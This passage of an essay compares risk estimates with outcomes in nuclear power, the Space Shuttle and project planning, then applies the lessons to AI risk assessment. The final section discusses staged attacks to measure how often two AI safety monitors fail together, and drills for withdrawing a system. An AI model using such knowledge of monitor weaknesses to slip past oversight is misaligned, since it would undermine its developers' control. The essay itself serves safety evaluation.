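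The nuclear industry disagreed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the meltdown figure was probably too pessimistic, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. The NRC sided with the reviewers and announced that it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Two months later, in March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study's analysts had identified an important pathway, whether or not their total was right. They had named small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident.

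### How many meltdowns to expect

A single accident is a weak test of a combined estimate. By about 2015, US reactors had run for roughly 3,840 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). Even if the chance of a meltdown was only 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, there was a 17 per cent chance of at least one over that period.

The worldwide record is longer, but analysts differ on which accidents to count. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, count five reactors with damaged cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, also counts two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. The table shows how likely each count would be if the study's 1 in 20,000 applied to every reactor and accidents were independent.

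| What the count includes | Accidents | Reactor-years | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 17% |
| World, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 15,247 | 4% |
| World, as Wheatley and colleagues count | 5 | 15,247 | About 1 in 900 |
| World, as Raju counts | 8 | 15,247 | About 1 in 700,000 |

The last two rows exaggerate the evidence against the study because they treat the three Fukushima meltdowns as unrelated, when one tsunami caused them all. Raju counts them separately because each reactor also contributes its own operating time, which is reasonable for an average rate but not for this test. Counting Fukushima once gives a 4 per cent chance, which suggests that the figure was too low for the world as a whole. Even that result depends on including Chernobyl, whose Soviet design the American analysts never assessed. Without Chernobyl, the chance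 is about 18 per cent.

Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, object to any such pooling because it ignores improvements made after each accident and treats all reactors as alike, although recent studies of US plants give accident rates from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per year. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* adds that most core melts happened in the industry's early years, many of them at experimental reactors.

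Siu and colleagues were writing for a regulator that relies on calculated risks, and partly to answer critics of those calculations, but their objection is sound. It also means the calculations are very hard to test. The average calculated rate for US plants is now about 5 in 100,000 per year. The US accident record alone is compatible with anything from 1 to 80 in 100,000, so it can't confirm or refute that average. Siu and colleagues also acknowledge that published ranges usually cover uncertain inputs but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Lewis and colleagues' complaint about narrow error bands therefore still applied nearly forty years later.

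Manufacturers claim far lower rates for new designs. The French company Areva put the chance of core damage in its EPR reactor at about 7 in 10 million per year. Raju started by treating all accident rates as equally likely, updated on the eight accidents, and found a negligible chance that the true rate was so low. The result held when Raju assumed that safety improved steadily over time, by at most a factor of 50. Areva's figure is about 740 times lower than the historical rate of 1 in 1,900, so this cap strongly affects the result. The accident record shows that existing reactors have been less safe than Areva claims the EPR is, but it can't rule out that a new design is that safe.

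The way engineers have reached such figures is a better reason to doubt them. In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, on the reasoning that three subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years. That is correct only if the subsystems fail independently. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju applies General Electric's reasoning to these generators and finds that if each had a 10 per cent chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion.

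### Learning from near misses

Accidents are rare, but near misses are common enough to give more data. Purple (1982), in *Board Notification*, an NRC memo, passed on the results of a study that had screened about 19,400 reports of problems at US reactors between 1969 and 1979. The analysts picked out 169 events that could have been the first stage of a serious accident. For each, they estimated the chance that the remaining safety systems would have failed too. The accident rate is then roughly

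(sum of the chances that each event would have led to core damage) / (reactor-years)

The estimate was between 1.7 and 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. Purple expected later safety improvements to remove about 85 per cent of this risk, but the remainder would still be 5 to 14 times the study's figure. The NRC later described the report as controversial because its estimate was so high. The estimate may have been high partly because the analysts gave Three Mile Island a 100 per cent chance of core damage, since the damage had happened. Wheatley and colleagues point out that a stuck valve there might have closed in time, so treating the damage as certain overstates the risk.

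Wheatley and colleagues analysed near misses and found that the US accident rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year. This encouragingly agrees with the rates that analysts now calculate for US plants. But the check isn't fully independent, because the chance that a near miss would have become an accident comes from the same kind of model that the check is meant to test. One of the researchers also works at a Swiss nuclear plant.

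Wheatley and colleagues also report that the NRC's models had not captured 30 per cent of the significant near misses in the US between 2000 and 2010. This is a rare measurement of what risk models leave out. An AI safety assessor could use it as a rough warning when choosing an allowance for missing pathways, although the models may have missed more or less than 30 per cent of the risk.

Estimates for individual parts were much more accurate. Siu and colleagues report that operating records broadly matched the failure rates analysts had assumed for components. The records also agreed with the calculations for four of the five types of whole safety system compared, and data were too scarce to judge the fifth. Early expert estimates of how often accidents would begin were too high. Most of the remaining doubt is therefore about how analysts combine the parts and what they leave out.

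### Two shuttles in 135 flights

The Space Shuttle is a simpler case, because nobody disputes how many were lost. Two were lost in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68: *Challenger* after launch in 1986 and *Columbia* during its return in 2003. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, found that working engineers had put the chance of a loss at about 1 in 100 per flight. Managers had put it at about 1 in 100,000, which he noted would mean only one expected loss in 300 years of daily launches.

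The chance of losing at least two shuttles in 135 flights was 39 per cent by the engineers' estimate and about one in a million by the managers'. The managers plainly understated the risk, but this is poor evidence about methods of combining estimates, because they had not built their figure from components in a way that anyone could check. The case shows how far an official number can differ from the engineers' views when an organisation is under pressure to keep flying.

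The managers would have made a better estimate with a cruder method that started from the past failure rate. Feynman described a safety officer who looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or 1 in 24. The officer judged that special care might lower the rate to about 1 in 100.

In 2011, as the shuttle programme was ending, NASA applied its latest risk model to the programme's whole history. It put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. At a constant risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights before it would have been only 8 per cent, so either NASA was lucky or its model overstates the early risk. NASA's analysts also knew by then what had destroyed both lost shuttles, so the new figures don't show what an assessor could have worked out in 1981.

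### Why projects run late

Project planners have a much larger record of failed estimates. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nine in ten cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28 per cent. Merge bias can't directly explain the overruns, because a project's cost is the sum of its tasks' costs, not the largest, but it may contribute indirectly, since delays cost money. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that promoters had deliberately understated costs to get their projects approved.

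A single task with no parallel paths gives some idea of how much optimism matters for delays. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students how long they would need to finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, with 27 if everything went as well as possible and 49 if everything went as badly as possible. They took 56 days on average.

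The PERT formulas turn these three predictions into a mean of 35 days and a standard deviation of 3.5, so the planner's estimate would have been 20 days too short before merging any paths. If a project had to wait for five such students, merge bias calculated from those figures would add about four days. The true spread was probably wider, which would increase the merge bias, but optimism would still be the bigger problem. Even the students' worst-case predictions were a week too short on average, and a PERT planner who relied on such predictions would set the upper limit of a task's distribution too low.

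Late starts make the causes of delay harder to separate. PERT planners assume that every task starts as soon as it can. If managers put off tasks that have slack, more paths become nearly critical and merge bias grows. Workers may also use up spare time instead of finishing early (the Parkinson effect), so early finishes don't make up for late ones. *Research Notes for Chapter 16* describes this effect in the records of an Armenian organisation, and notes that surprisingly little has been published on how actual task times compare with estimates. Nobody can therefore say with confidence what share of a typical delay comes from each cause.

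Some of PERT's errors make a project look riskier than it is. Ballesteros-Pérez explains that PERT planners overstate the variance of a project's finish time when paths run in parallel, because the latest of several finish times varies less than the finish time of a single path. With ten equal, independent paths, the true standard deviation is about 59 per cent of PERT's.

PERT understates the chance of a very late finish, even though overstating the variance might seem cautious. It gives the project with ten paths a 2 per cent chance of finishing more than two standard deviations late, when the true chance is 21 per cent. The extra variance only makes very early finishes look more likely than they are.

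Even the claim that PERT overstates variance may not hold in practice. Baker and Trietsch report that, for nine projects from the Armenian organisation, PERT would "grossly underestimate" the true variance, which they blame on the assumption that tasks overrun independently. They were proposing a replacement for PERT, and they called for others to test it.

### When caution piles up

Assessors can also overstate a risk by choosing a cautious value for every factor. Suppose an environmental assessor estimates how much of a chemical people absorb from a polluted site by multiplying its concentration in the water by the amount they drink and the number of years they live there. Each factor is lognormal, with a 95th percentile three times its median. The assessor uses the 95th percentile for all three.

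The result is 27 times what the medians would give. If the factors are independent, the true 95th percentile is only 6.7 times as high, because people who live beside the most polluted water are rarely also the heaviest drinkers and the longest residents. The assessor's figure is four times the true 95th percentile and about 14 times the mean, and only about 1 person in 450 would exceed it. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, worked out this effect for multiplied inputs. When an assessor sets n equally uncertain inputs of this kind to their 95th percentiles, the result lies

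1.645 × √n

standard deviations above the median on a logarithmic scale, instead of 1.645. With five inputs, the chance of exceeding the result is about 1 in 8,500.

If the uncertainties were fully shared, so that one unknown fact pushed all three factors up together, 27 times the median would be the correct 95th percentile, not an overstatement. An attacker's chance of success at every step depends on how capable the AI system is, so an AI assessor who enters high values for every step may be less overcautious than the formula suggests.

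Siu and colleagues recommend that analysts make their estimates realistic and leave any safety margin to the decision-maker. They quote a warning from the NRC's advisory committee that caution at both stages can lead to "self-deception" or wasted resources. They also note that analysts often begin with cautious assumptions and refine only the scenarios that look important, which leaves the estimates for minor scenarios too high. A developer could make the same mistake by assuming a skilled attacker, weak safeguards and maximum damage for every pathway, which would inflate the listed risks without accounting for missing ones.

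### A trial of one component

AI risk assessors have a good test of at least one component estimate, that of how much a language model helps a beginner do laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. The tasks modelled the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

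The result suggests that the models could give less practical help than their scores on written tests implied. An assessor who saw o3 match the virologists on paper and took that as a measure of how much it would help a novice would have overestimated this component.

The trial does not rule out a moderate benefit, however. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with AI. Pooling the results of individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. A doubling is within that range, but an assessor who had assumed a fivefold increase would have to explain the result. The models tested are also well over a year old. Anthropic now treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help with known biological weapons, so a trial with current models could easily come out differently.

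### What AI assessors could test now

No one can test an estimate of the total risk in this way. Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened and that near misses are poorly documented. At 95 per cent confidence, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only yearly risks above about 26 per cent. Such a record would barely help distinguish a yearly risk of 2.5 per cent from one in a million.

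Smaller harms happen often enough that forecasts of them can be tested within a year. In the earlier cyber example, the model predicted 12.5 successful attacks a year without AI, and about 26 once AI raised the success rate of each step. If the true average were 12.5, the chance of seeing 26 or more in a year would be less than 1 in 1,000. Modellers could publish such forecasts in advance and compare them with what happens. Human experts' and a language model's estimates of total ransomware risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, so even rough data on losses could show which was closer.

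Isolating AI's contribution would be harder. Jackson and colleagues warn that sources differ widely in their estimates of damage, and that databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI was involved. As more attackers use AI, there will also be fewer attacks without it to compare against. Forecasts of total losses would avoid this difficulty, but modellers would still need trials with recruited participants to estimate AI's contribution.

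AI developers could copy the nuclear industry's analysis of near misses. Anthropic's failure to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months would be an obvious candidate. An analyst would estimate how many dangerous requests got through and how likely any of them was to lead to an attack, then add up the results for many such incidents. Doing so would require much fuller incident reporting than exists now. Jackson and colleagues suggest a neutral body to collect these reports, like the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because companies were reluctant to give information directly to their regulator.

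Developers can also test some of the rules for combining estimates. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of attacks. Out of 1,000 staged attacks, both should miss about 10 if they fail independently, and about 18 if a tenth of each monitor's failures come from a cause that affects both. A developer could run the 1,000 attacks and use the number that both monitors missed in its safety case, instead of multiplying the two failure rates. Real attackers might still find shared weaknesses that the staged attacks didn't test.

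Developers could also hold unannounced drills to test claims about their own staff, such as the claim that they can detect a new kind of attack and withdraw a system within seven days. Three failures in ten drills would discredit a claimed success rate of 99 per cent. Supporting that claim with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 drills in a row without a failure.
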